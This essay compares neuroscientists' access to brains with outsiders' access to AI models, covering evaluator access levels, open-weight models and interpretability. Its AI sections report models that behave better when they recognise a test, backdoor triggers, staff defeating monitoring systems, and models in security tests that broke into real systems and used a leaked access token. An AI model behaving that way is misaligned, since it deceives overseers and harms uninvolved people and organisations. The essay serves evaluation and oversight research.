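They found that wiring and a known task often leave several possible patterns of activity. According to the abstract of a seminar on the work, published by World Wide (2024), recording a small subset of neurons can remove this ambiguity, and the theory can identify the most useful neurons to record. This is encouraging for research on mammals, where recording every neuron is unrealistic. But the result assumes that the student has the right wiring, and the worm experiments suggest that some important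 signals don't appear on the wiring map.

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), researchers tried to recover a simulated fish circuit whose true connections they knew. A model without wiring information largely missed the input from one group of neurons to another and relied instead on false feedback within the second group. A model given a map of which neurons connected, but not how strongly, recovered the pattern of signs and strengths.

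### Driving chosen neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recordings alone often cannot determine a model's parameters, and that researchers also need to see how a brain responds when they disturb it. The main tool for this is optogenetics, in which researchers add a gene for a light-sensitive protein to neurons. The protein is often a channel that lets in charged particles when light reaches it, which makes the neuron fire.

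In the simplest experiments, light illuminates a whole area and affects every neuron there that makes the protein. Researchers can limit the effect by adding its gene to only one kind of cell. Shiu and colleagues tested 106 cell types this way, although they could not choose individual neurons within a type.

*Holographic stimulation* can target single cells. A device splits a laser beam into many small spots and aims each at a different cell body, while a microscope records how other neurons respond. Experiments in mouse cortex typically stimulate tens of neurons at once, and the largest have stimulated hundreds. Even 1,000 would be only one in every 50,000 to 70,000 neurons in a mouse's brain. Each extra target requires more laser power, which heats the tissue, and the light may also activate parts of neighbouring cells.

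Neuropixels Opto can reach deeper areas because it carries light sources on the same needle as its electrodes. It can excite or silence neurons near one part of the probe while recording their spikes. But the light spreads, so it affects any nearby neuron with the right light-sensitive protein. The probe is therefore better for controlling small regions or identifying cell types than for driving one particular cell.

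Stimulation is also a demanding test for models. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared standard networks fitted to cortical recordings with ones that had additional biological constraints. The constrained networks were better at predicting outcomes under conditions absent from their training data.

Researchers can also use stimulation to build the model. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining a wiring map with stimulation to estimate how strongly one neuron affects another, even when unrecorded neurons influence both. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which stimulation can reveal a system's hidden dynamics, and applies the approach to people with electrodes inside their skulls. The researchers had to ignore signals from the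 electrodes delivering the stimulation, because the stimulation overwhelmed them.

The worm comes closest to allowing control of any neuron, but Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time. The 188 neurons in the head form 17,578 pairs. Stimulating each pair once, at 30-second intervals, would take 146 hours, or about 220 worms at 40 minutes each. Stimulating every group of three would take far longer. Wiring and chemical state would also differ from worm to worm.

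In an artificial network with 188 units, the same experiment would take 17,578 short runs, all starting from exactly the same state. Driving all 188 units at once would be no harder than driving two.

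## What outside researchers can see of frontier AI models

Some outsiders can see more of a frontier model than others. Anyone can type questions into a public interface. An evaluator under contract with the developer can often test a model before its release. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and examine its weights and internal computations.

### Three kinds of outsider

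A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks the next token, and the process repeats. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. The company that runs a model can show or hide any of this.

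*Gradients*, which are deeper inside the model, measure how much a small change in each weight or activation would change the result. Developers use them for training, and researchers can use them to find which internal parts an answer depended on.

| | Public interface | Evaluator under contract | Downloader of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes, behind safety filters | Yes, often before release and sometimes without filters | Yes |
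| Reasoning text | Often only a summary | Sometimes in full | In full |
| Log-probabilities | Sometimes, for the likeliest tokens | Sometimes | For every token |
| Activations and gradients | No | No known case for a closed model by January 2026 | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | A general description | Broad topics at most | Usually a general description |
| What they can change | Prompts and some settings; for some models, extra training through the company's service | Sometimes also safety filters, or the version of the model | Anything |

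Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model answers a question dangerously once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this happen at least once, since 1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95. Someone with full log-probabilities can feed in the dangerous answer and calculate its probability in a single pass:

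log P(answer) = Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

This gives the probability of one exact wording, so it works best for short answers such as "yes" or "no". An interface that reports only the few most likely tokens may also leave out the one a researcher needs.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can inspect the whole model, but often not its training data, because companies that publish weights often keep the data private. Developers of closed models also disclose little about their training data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on openness, gave OpenAI a 0 for explaining how it acquired the data for its models o3 and o4-mini. The company had named only broad sources: the public internet, partners, users and paid trainers.

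### Three levels of access for evaluators

Evaluators' access varies so much from one test to the next that "external testing" means little by itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common scale. It distinguishes access to the model, information about the model and time to test it, and combines them into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

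| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: outputs, full reasoning text, versions from different stages of training or without safety training, filters on or off | Grey-box: extra training on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how tokens are picked, responses of the safety filters | White-box: all activations, gradients and logits, training towards a goal the evaluator defines, the filters themselves |
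| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, available tools, the company's statements about its own tests | Detailed test methods and settings | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

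Charnock and colleagues classify viewing a model's inner activations as grey-box access, but their scale includes activations only at AL3, not at AL2. This matters for a comparison with brains because an evaluator with AL2 access could retrain a model and read its log-probabilities without being able to record the activation of a single unit.

More of one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, a developer or an attacker may have trained a hidden trigger into a model that makes it misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Evaluators are unlikely to find the phrase by sampling, even if they know a lot about the training data, but the trigger may be easier to find in the model's internals. Evaluators also need enough time, because they can't make much use of full test reports or white-box tools in a few days.

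### European rules and actual practice

The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies its AI Act. The Code calls on signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. It does distinguish "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways and that using best practice does not guarantee compliance.

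The Code is more definite about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have often had far less. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the time at one week for both this model and Claude Sonnet 4. Even a full week is five business days, a quarter of the Code's figure.

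Three weeks or less was enough time to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed in that time. These evaluations were given less time than AL1 calls for, although AL1 is supposed to describe best practice.

Companies have offered several parts of AL2, but not as a standard package. OpenAI has let outsiders train its models on their own data and view log-probabilities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown British and American government testers details of their safety filters. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and no outside evaluation that had white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so companies may have provided more privately. They think frontier companies could readily provide AL2, because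 existing legal and technical safeguards can handle most of the added risk.

### What internals reveal about test awareness

The main argument for giving outside researchers more access is that a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the model may recognise those too. Evaluators can look for remarks about testing in the chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

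Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, from its system card, the safety document that Anthropic published about the model. The model's text showed awareness of being tested in 0.8 per cent of cases, while its activations showed signs of unstated awareness in 6.5 per cent. To examine the activations, Anthropic's researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a pattern in the activations, and a tool that translates activations into words.

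Neither figure is a direct count of what the model had recognised. If p is the true share of cases with unstated awareness, s the share of them that the method detects, and f its rate of false alarms, then

observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the method caught every real case, p would be 5.6 per cent with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 1.6 per cent with a rate of 5 per cent. If it missed half the real cases and had a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, p would be about 11 per cent. Apollo Research does not give the error rates. It also cites a later Anthropic method that found signs of unstated awareness 16 per cent of the time, but does not specify whether the model and tests were the same, so the difference between 6.5 and 16 per cent doesn't show that detection improved.

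Interventions provide better evidence that test awareness affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns related to this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This resembles silencing a group of neurons and has a similar weakness, because the suppression may also disturb something else.

Apollo Research and OpenAI tried a different intervention on OpenAI's o3, editing its chain of thought and letting it continue. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The starting rates probably differ because a remark can be removed only where the model has already made one. The researchers needed permission to edit the model's reasoning, which an ordinary interface does not allow, but they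 did not need access to its activations.

These results are a strong argument for letting evaluators see and edit the full chain of thought. The argument for giving them access to activations is promising but less settled. Apollo Research argues that training can hide a bad goal from a model's text more easily than from its activations, but it has not tested this with an experiment. Apollo would also benefit from deeper access, since it evaluates models for the leading companies. Still, the figures on Mythos Preview illustrate its complaint well, because Anthropic produced them by looking inside the model and an evaluator with black-box access could not have checked them.

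Apollo Research therefore proposes *access parity*. If a company's own testers use activations or suppress test awareness, outside evaluators should be able to do the same, unless the company can show that they don't need to. The Code already mentions activations, gradients and logits when it describes adequate access for in-house evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

During 2026, evaluators began to examine companies' internal documents, monitoring systems and unreleased models. This was the largest growth in outside access that year, but the seven measures of access don't capture it. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from frontier models, did much of the work.

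Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR says one of its staff then spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

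METR has also checked the companies' reasoning about risk. In February, Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of staff who used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

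A review in October was similarly mixed about a different risk, that models might pursue aims of their own in high-stakes work. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they thought this was mostly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose.

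The reviewers saw little beyond the internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team would have broader access, similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

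The new arrangement soon let an evaluator learn more, but little of the extra information reached the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

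On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Access to a company's people and documents also differs from access to a model's internals. An evaluator may be able to read every internal test report but not record the model's activations. An evaluator with only the activations couldn't tell whether the company had miscounted a survey.

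A company that can record everything its model does still has to choose which records to search, and outside scrutiny can help it find what it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. A fourth came to light after staff gathered transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

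### Why developers hold back

Companies have commercial reasons for limiting access, but some of their security concerns are real. Even log-probabilities can reveal trade secrets. A model calculates its many thousands of logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and an outsider with enough outputs can work out how long that list is. Activations and gradients reveal more, and could in some cases help someone reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who has a version without safety training could misuse it or have it stolen. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another.

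Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Outside tests can also harm other people. In July 2026 UK AISI asked models to break into a simulated computer network. It switched off safety filters to measure what the models could do, and gave them internet access to download tools. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

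OpenAI (2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events that UK AISI identified. In one, it used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. UK AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. In a separate test by Irregular, a security company, a configuration error connected OpenAI models to the internet. The test target's made-up name happened to match that of a real website, and a model broke into the site.

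After these incidents, OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and when to stop a test. The announcement listed no completed changes to evaluators' access.

The incidents are a good reason to contain tests better but a weak argument against white-box access. They happened because models that could take actions had a route to the internet, and reading activations would not have given those models another route. Theft of weights and leaks of trade secrets are the more relevant objections.

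Several proposals would let evaluators study a model's internals without taking a copy of the weights. The simplest is an interface through which an evaluator requests measurements or interventions while the model stays on the company's servers. Evaluators could also work on site, with expiring accounts and a log of everything they do. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer, could run an evaluator's test on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the weights used in it.

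Enclaves and proofs are not yet practical for routine use on large models because they need too much computation or coordination. An interface for activations is much closer to existing practice. Its main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and possible delays to a release, which Charnock and colleagues think companies could reduce by agreeing on standard procedures and giving evaluators a single contact person.

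### Open-weight models and the computers to study them

Researchers can record the units of an open-weight model without the developer's permission. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the best closed models by some months. This delay doesn't matter much for research into how language models work in general, but it matters more for research into behaviour that first appears in the newest models. If more capable models get better at hiding their awareness of tests, as Apollo Research expects, researchers with older models may miss this problem.

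The hardware can be a bigger obstacle than the delay. To run a model at a reasonable speed, a researcher has to hold all its weights in fast memory:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte. Storing it requires 13 AI processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed to run the calculation. At two bytes per weight, it requires 25.

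Recording activations also takes a lot of storage. Suppose a model has 60 layers and passes 7,000 numbers from each layer to the next. Saving these at two bytes each takes 60 × 7,000 × 2 = 840,000 bytes per token, or 840 gigabytes for a million tokens. Researchers can avoid much of this by saving only the layers they need, since they can run the same text again if they need the others.

Changing the whole model takes more memory. A common training method stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which at least quadruples memory use. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights would then need eight terabytes, or 100 of the same processors. Training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged takes much less memory. University groups can also use smaller models, though these are further from the frontier.

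Resource demands have limited even professional evaluators. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Because the training took so many resources, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the work. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with enough resources can repeat such an experiment, but the company can no longer withdraw the model if the result is alarming.

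White-box tests of open models have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning the models had missed, and these results are much of the evidence that such tests are useful. It is harder to establish whether a particular finding carries over to a closed model, because outsiders can't look for the same internal pattern there. They can only check whether the closed model's outputs match what the finding predicts.

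Comparisons with the best public models also understate how far outsiders are from the frontier, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers one, called Model 2, which in mid-July 2026 was the company's most capable model, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. It was only for internal use, so the public did not have even black-box access to it.

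## Whether access to brains is catching up with outsiders' access to AI

Whether access to brains is catching up depends on which brain and which outsider are compared. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can record everything in it, and no recording of a brain comes close to that. Someone who uses a closed model through its public interface can't record a single unit, so neuroscientists have had better access than that since they first recorded one neuron.

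### The seven measures side by side

The table gives roughly the best result so far on each measure. Entries in the same row often come from different experiments, so no single animal has produced all of them.

| | Coverage | Time resolution | Duration | Wiring | Connection strengths | Intervention | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About half | 1.7 images a second | 16 minutes a session | Complete maps of about ten worms | Estimates from synapse counts | Single neurons, one at a time | Same named neurons in every worm, but varying synapses |
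| Larval zebrafish | About 50–90%; at 200 images a second, 24% in the published count and up to 33% in an earlier one | 1 image a second, or 200 | 2 hours, or 200 seconds at the higher speed | Whole brains scanned, proofreading unfinished | Estimates for small regions | Mostly regions, not single cells | A different fish each time |
| Fly | Most cells in the top third of the central brain | Over 10 images a second | 12 hours, for a few cells | Nearly all neurons, about 40% of connections | Estimates from synapse counts | Chosen cell types | Same cell types in every fly |
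| Mouse | Up to 2% | 2 images a second; single spikes for about 1,000 neurons | Hours; months with implanted probes | 0.2% of the brain, mostly not proofread | Rough estimates from synapse size | Tens to hundreds of chosen neurons | Different neurons in every mouse |
| Human | About one neuron in 86 million | Single spikes | One operation; much longer with an implant | 0.00008% of the brain, mostly not proofread | Rough estimates from synapse size | Tissue near an electrode | One patient at a time |
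| Closed model, public interface | None | None | Outputs only, while the model is on offer | None | None | Prompts, some settings, sometimes extra training | Same version for everyone, until the company changes it |
| Closed model, contracted evaluator | None known by January 2026 | None known | Usually days to weeks | None | None | Sometimes also safety filters and reasoning text | Same version during the test |
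| Open-weight model | Every unit | Every step | As long as the computing budget lasts | Complete | Every weight | Any unit or weight | Identical copies, permanently |

Fish and flies are well ahead of closed models on coverage and wiring. A fish researcher can film most of a brain, and a fly researcher can look up the main synaptic partners of nearly any neuron. But closed models score zero on both measures, so recording a single neuron would be enough to beat them on coverage. The animals' lead is therefore due more to how little companies disclose than to recent progress in neuroscience.

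Closed models are easier to study than brains when a researcher needs to test the same subject many times. The researcher can ask a model the same question in thousands of new conversations, and a colleague elsewhere can repeat the test on an identical copy. An animal changes during the experiment. Zanichelli and colleagues note that zebrafish start to get used to repeated stimuli at only five days old. Repeated testing can be difficult with models too, because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, caps on how often people can query a public model may leave a test too small to give statistically reliable results.

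Models also leave longer records. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed, recordings of neural activity were at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life. Outsiders can collect a closed model's behaviour for as long as the company offers the model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets neural activity against behaviour, and a camera could also film a fly's behaviour for its whole life. But many copies of a model can run at once, and their behaviour is already searchable text.

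### One token and one image of a fish

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much an outsider can read from an open-weight model. China's DeepSeek (2026) released it in April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify its 1.6 trillion weights. According to *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a summary of the published configuration, the model has 61 layers, each of which works on a list of 7,168 numbers. An outsider who saved only these lists would have 61 × 7,168 = 437,248 numbers per token.

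Most of the model's units sit inside the layers, in groups called experts. Each layer has 385 experts with 3,072 units each, but only seven of them process any given token. Leaving out the parts of the model that link tokens to one another, the counts are

all units: 61 × 385 × 3,072 ≈ 72.1 million

units in use for one token: 61 × 7 × 3,072 ≈ 1.31 million

The model therefore has slightly more of these units than a mouse's brain has neurons, and uses less than 2 per cent of them at a time. Coverage is still complete, because a researcher knows which units were not used.

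One image of the *ZAPBench* fish contains values for 71,721 neurons, about an eighteenth as many values as DeepSeek-V4-Pro produces for one token. All 7,879 images, taken over two hours, contain about 565 million values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produces that many in 431 tokens, or roughly 300 words of English. Someone using a closed model through its public interface can't see any of these values.

Values from the model and the fish aren't equivalent, because calcium signals are noisy and slow and neurons are more complicated than units. One could reasonably count a neuron as a hundred or a thousand units, which would give the fish a higher count than the model, but the closed model's count would still be zero.

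Researchers who download the model still need enough memory to hold it. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the experts' weights use only four bits each, which brings the whole model to roughly 0.8 terabytes. Researchers would need about 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. But anyone who kept the April files can go on studying the same network, even though DeepSeek released a newer version in August, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists at 1.7 trillion weights.

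### Is the gap closing?

There is a good case that access to brains is catching up, at least for small animals. Recording bandwidth has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and researchers now have nearly complete maps of the neurons in flies. They are also preparing a wiring map of the ZAPBench fish, which would give them both activity and wiring for most of one vertebrate's brain. This progress accumulates because published wiring maps remain available to everyone, whereas outsiders lose access to a closed model when the company withdraws it.

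The case that access to brains is not catching up is strongest for the human brain, where coverage is still about one neuron in 86 million and physical limits severely restrict live recording. Outsiders can still read everything in open-weight models, even as the models get bigger. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes one of them, Kimi K3, which has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights. Outsiders also gained more access to closed models in 2026, although mostly to documents and staff rather than activations.

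Overall, neuroscientists are slowly approaching complete access in the worm, the fish and the fly. They are nowhere near it in mammals.

### Physics and permission

Physics limits what anyone can record from a brain, but outsiders can't see inside a closed model because its developer chooses not to share the access it already has. The developer could change that decision immediately.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the model's weights on 26 July. On the day the weights came out, outsiders went from being able to record none of its units to being able to record all of them. Calcium imaging took about five years to go from recording a few thousand neurons in 2008 to recording most of a fish's brain in 2013.

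Growth in neural recording has a doubling time, which researchers can estimate and, with caution, extrapolate. Outsiders' access to closed AI models has no such trend, because it depends on a few companies' decisions and on any laws that constrain them. Comparing the two as if they were in a race is therefore misleading.

Access to human brains, like access to AI models, depends partly on permission, so better probes alone would not be enough. Companies have security reasons for withholding weights. Surgeons place electrodes in people only when this fits with the patient's treatment or an approved trial, whereas researchers who study artificial networks don't need to deal with ethics boards, as Olah observes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*.

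Developers can also withdraw permission to study their models, whereas improvements in microscopes last. A developer that publishes weights today may keep its next model closed. A company that controls access can also influence which results outsiders obtain. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable, independent access would make it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

### Can an open-weight model stand in for a closed one?

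Neuroscientists use larval zebrafish partly because they can't record a whole human brain, and AI researchers use open-weight models partly because they can't inspect the internals of closed ones. The open-weight model is the closer substitute in most respects. A human brain has about 860,000 times as many neurons as a larval zebrafish's, and zebrafish have no language. Open-weight and closed language models can take the same tests and often score similarly.

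*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its model is about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52 on a combined index, compared with 54 for the best open-weight models and 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a newer open-weight model that beat two versions of GPT-5.6 on a simulated banking task. The model was still clearly behind on expert scientific reasoning, and GPT-5.6 was no longer the newest closed model by then.

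However, models with similar scores can still work differently inside. The trained models of the fly's visual system could perform almost equally well with opposite direction preferences, even though their wiring was identical. Two language models with different designs and training data could differ even more. Behaviour that comes from one company's safety training may be absent from another company's model.

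Data from one animal does not always help predict brain activity in another of the same species. Zanichelli and colleagues report that first training a model on two other fish did not improve its predictions of the ZAPBench fish's activity. They caution against reading much into a single attempt, and the digital twins of mouse cortex did benefit from other mice's data.

Methods may transfer better than findings. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then applying the result to larger brains. AI researchers could likewise develop a test on an open-weight model, where they can check whether it works, and then have it run on a closed model if the company that owns it agrees.

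### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

All of this assumes that more access leads to more understanding. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested that assumption on the MOS 6502, the 1970s chip used in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, were connected. A simulation built from this map could run real games while showing the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

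Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It reads an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to that description. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours, and counted a transistor switching on as a spike.

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
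|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", one of which stores the chip's state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 186 that stopped only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The tuned examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
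| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | What the transistors were computing |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the reverse influence in Pitfall and linked two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong |
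| Reducing all the transistors' activity to six patterns | The clock, and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The experiment on disabling transistors shows how a correct result can mislead. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first image. They reported that 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped one. (These add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 186 do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, which only one game happened to need at that point, so "Donkey Kong transistors" would be the wrong name for those that stopped only Donkey Kong.

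Jonas and Kording acknowledged that their tests were narrow, since they recorded only the first seconds of each game and every game mixes many operations. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, sees a similar problem in neuroscience, where experiments on freely behaving animals make it harder to know what is driving a neuron. He suggests studying both animals and AI models with puzzles and games, which are richer than standard laboratory tasks but still have clear rules.

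### Is a brain like a chip?

The study divided neuroscientists. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably, have backup circuits, rewire themselves as they learn and have no software separate from their hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic. He agreed that current methods might never reveal how the brain computes, but thought the right dataset would still be useful.

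*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, suggests why the methods might work better on brains than on a computer chip. Engineers design each layer of a computer to work independently of the others, so a transistor has no particular connection to anything in a game. Brains and artificial networks develop through many small changes that depend on how well the whole system performs, so their parts may come to track things in the outside world. This would explain why researchers can find neurons that respond to a particular person, or predictably change a language model's behaviour by increasing the activity of a few units. The essay presents this as a guess, but it is plausible, and it would make the chip a harder test than a brain.

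*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial networks as a fairer test than the chip, because they resemble brains more closely and are just as accessible. Work on these networks has already cast doubt on neuroscientists' common assumption that strong tuning is a sign that a neuron matters for a task. In artificial networks, tuning matters much less than expected, and stronger tuning can even go with worse performance.

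Language models are an even larger test, and so far complete access to them has brought only partial understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current explanations typically cover a narrow set of abilities, prompts or units. It also notes that linear probes of a model's activations are essentially the same as an established method for analysing brain scans. Both fields can therefore make the same mistake, because a probe may find information that the network never uses, much as some transistors tracked brightness without controlling it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise urges caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

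### Forty years with the worm's wiring map

The worm's connectome dates from 1986, but nobody can yet use it to reproduce everything the animal does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts, including OpenWorm, which began in 2011 and produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons sent signals to its body but received no sensory feedback, and the developers had to use data from other species to fill in many ion channels. BAAIWorm added sensory feedback in 2024, and its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do. But it simulates only 136 of the roughly 300 neurons, and its developers chose the properties of the synapses to match recorded activity instead of measuring them.

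Another team trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology. The networks could predict activity for about 14 to 20 seconds. Judging by how the error fell as the team added data, extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

These results show that a wiring map isn't enough, but they don't show whether complete data would be. Nobody has ever had complete data on a worm. Researchers haven't measured most synaptic strengths, record only about half the neurons at a time and see few of the chemical signals. A worm researcher could fairly reply to the pessimists that the experiment hasn't been done. The chip and the language models are better evidence on whether complete data is enough, because someone with full access can observe everything in them.

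### What access is good for

Access still matters because it lets researchers find out when an explanation is wrong. Lindsay describes a cycle in which researchers analyse a network, hypothesise how it works, predict the effect of a change, and then make that change. If the prediction fails, the explanation was plausible but wrong. For example, researchers could test whether a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong by running other programs on the simulated chip.

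A round of this cycle can take minutes with an open-weight model, but may take weeks in a worm or a fly. In a person, the necessary experiment is often impossible. Outsiders studying a closed model can form hypotheses about its internals from what it writes, but only the company can test them by changing a unit.

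## What better brain data would and would not do for AI alignment

One objection to neuro-inspired alignment is that it seems backwards to look for guidance in the system that is harder to observe. Neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of a person's neurons at once, while an AI company can read everything inside its own models.

The objection is strongest against plans to copy a whole brain. A partial record may be enough to borrow something specific, such as the ability to recognise an object in a doctored photograph, so the objection is weaker there. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, and the main ones need very different data.

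| Proposal | Data it needs | Do they exist? | Would more neurons help? | Would more wiring help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train AI on brain recordings | Many hours from people or animals as they look, listen or decide | For vision, yes; for moral decisions, barely | Somewhat; cleaner and longer recordings would help more | Little |
| Copy innate drives | Circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the reward signals they produce | For a few drives in mice and flies | Yes, in those regions | Yes, a lot |
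| Emulate a brain | Wiring, activity and chemistry of a whole brain | Not for any animal | Yes | Yes |
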